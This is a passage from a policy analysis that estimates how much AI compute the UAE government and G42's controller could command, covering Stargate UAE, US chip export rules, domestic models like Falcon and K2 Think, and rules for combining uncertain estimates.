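| Khazna and Core42 | G42's data center and cloud companies | Sheikh Tahnoon, through G42 |
| MGX | AI investment fund that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024 | Sheikh Tahnoon, chairman |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi state fund | Sheikh Mansour, another brother, chairman since 2023 |
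| Armed forces | May import AI chips without a license | The president, as supreme commander |

Microsoft is the main outside check on G42. It invested $1.5 billion in the company, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). The two companies also have a binding agreement on cybersecurity, export controls, responsible AI and knowing who their customers are. Most of the agreement protects American technology from China, and only the part on responsible AI seems likely to limit what the UAE government does at home. Lee reports that funds in the region are also discussing a share in a $20 to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. Their investment could make OpenAI less willing to refuse their governments.

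G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American investors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The July rule that let G42 import chips without a license, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), gives that approval only until April 6, 2027. G42 has to apply again if it has not become a US company by then. If it does become one, a dataset that assigns chips by headquarters would count Stargate's 253,000 H100e as American, even though the chips had not moved and Tahnoon might still choose the managers.

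The same rule exempts government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors, which need separate approval. The army can therefore buy chips more easily than a state oil company or a public university run as a corporation.

### Domestic models

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models, is one of the UAE's two main groups of model developers. Its Falcon 180B was one of the largest open-weight models when it came out in September 2023, but training it took only about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1% of what Grok 4 took two years later. The institute trained it on Amazon's cloud, so even a government laboratory depended on an American operator for its flagship model.

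The other group is G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In September 2025 they released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed K2 Think's reported test scores. The model was not at the frontier when it came out, so it is now more than 15 months behind. Newer Emirati models may be closer, but any open-weight one must be further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails by three months.

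This gap hardly limits the government, because a ministry can download K3.1 Pro and run it on three servers. The local developers matter more for their engineers than for their models, since those engineers could retrain such a model and keep it running without foreign help.

### The profile

In the table, "high" confidence means that an organization with direct knowledge of the figure published it. "Medium" means that a credible outsider reported or estimated it, and "low" means that the entry depends on a guess.

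| Entry | Range | Source date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, installed | 6,900 H100e | November 2025 | High |
| Microsoft, licensed in 2025 | 0 to 19,000 H100e running | November 2025 | Medium |
| G42, outside Stargate | 0 to 88,000 H100e running | November 2025 | Low |
| Stargate UAE now | 0 MW | November 2026 | Medium |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW, 253,000 H100e | November 2026 | Medium |
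| Stargate UAE, full size | 1,000 MW, 1.3 to 2.0 million H100e, in 2028 or later | November 2026 | Low |
| Rest of the campus | Up to 4,000 MW, no date | September 2026 | Low |
| Amazon and other clouds | Unknown | None | None |
| Ministries and armed forces | Unknown | None | None |
| Control of G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon, stake unknown | September 2026 | Medium |
| Best domestic model | More than 3 months behind, probably over a year | December 2026 | Low |

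G42's upper figure of 88,000 comes from the 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. It assumes that G42 received them all and runs them somewhere other than Stargate, which is unlikely. But G42 has been free to buy more since July, so the true number could be higher. Some chips have certainly arrived. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* links to a report in which the UAE's ambassador to Washington says that the country has received a first batch of next-generation chips.

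Customs data cannot narrow the total much, because Epoch AI's figures leave 18% for countries other than the United States and China, or about 8 million H100e in July.

### How much the government can command

| What counts | December 5, 2026 | Once Stargate's first phase is running |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the territory | 7,000 to 114,000 H100e | 260,000 to 367,000 |
| What state-linked companies own | 0 to 88,000 | 0 to 341,000, most likely above 253,000 |
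| What still runs the day after US providers withdraw | 0 to 88,000 | 0 to 88,000 |

All three rows leave out the unknown chips of the ministries and armed forces, and the first also leaves out Amazon and the other cloud providers. The second row counts G42 as state-linked because of Tahnoon's office. The second row's range is wide because Oracle, rather than G42, might own Stargate's chips.

The territorial figure overstates the compute that could be used in a sudden seizure of power, because police could occupy Microsoft's buildings but could not log in to its systems. The figure is more realistic in normal times, when the government can pay Microsoft and OpenAI for capacity. The ownership figure has a similar weakness once Stargate opens, because G42 may own chips that only OpenAI's and Oracle's staff can use.

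The last row applies the disconnection test, so it is the best guide to what the government could do against its suppliers' wishes, but it covers only the first day. If engineers got Stargate's Nvidia chips working again within a few weeks, the figure would rise towards the ownership figure. It would not keep growing, because the UAE has no other source of comparable chips. Hancock (2026) describes how much the Gulf's plans depend on Nvidia in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, and reports that members of Congress are pressing for tighter chip controls.

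The choice among the three answers makes no difference for text surveillance. Under the earlier assumptions, reading the messages of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents would take about ten H100s. The armed forces can now import that many without US approval. Running 500,000 agents would take 116,000 H100s, which is about the highest figure for the whole territory today. Stargate's first phase could run twice that many agents.

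The disconnection test does not cover cutoffs caused by war. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted six months after the attacks. The Straits Times reports that officials are considering moving the most sensitive data, such as the military's, to facilities inside mountains. If they do, another attack could cut off AI for hospitals and companies but not for the military.

### Rules for combining the entries

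Plenty of one necessary input cannot make up for a lack of another. If Stargate had all 253,000 H100e in place but only 50 of its 200 megawatts connected, it could run a quarter of them, or about 63,000. Averaging 100% for chips and 25% for power would give 158,000, which is too high. The analyst should use the lowest of the capacities that chips, power and staff each allow, and enter zero if the group cannot log in.

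The analyst should combine inputs differently when they can replace one another. A group needs only one good model, so the entry for models should reflect the best one it can get. If OpenAI withdrew its models, that entry would fall only to the level of the best open-weight model. Owned and rented chips can be added together, as long as no chip is counted twice.

The total should include any unknown holdings as a variable. If the armed forces hold *x* H100e, the territory's total is 7,000 to 114,000 H100e plus *x*. Leaving *x* out treats it as zero, and that assumption is least safe for the armed forces, the group that matters most in a coup. The ranges in the profile are outer limits because they run from the sum of all the low figures to the sum of all the high ones.

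An analyst should not publish a single score if the ranking depends on arbitrary weights. Suppose the UAE scored 90 for scale and 20 for independence from foreign providers, and another country scored 40 and 60. With equal weights, the UAE would lead 55 to 50. With 40% of the weight on scale and 60% on independence, it would trail 48 to 52. The data provide no reason to prefer either set of weights. The ranking is the same under any weights only when one country scores at least as high as the other on every measure.

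### The most important missing fact

The opening of Stargate's first phase, perhaps within weeks, will change the national compute total most, and satellite images and company announcements should show when it happens. The most important unknown about control is whether G42 can run its own jobs there without consent from OpenAI and Oracle. If it can, Sheikh Tahnoon could have enough compute for about 1.1 million agents on the first day of a crisis; otherwise, he would start with whatever compute G42 and the armed forces run elsewhere. Whether G42 can do so depends on who holds the administrator accounts, how much capacity the contract reserves for the UAE, and whether G42 can dismiss the operators.
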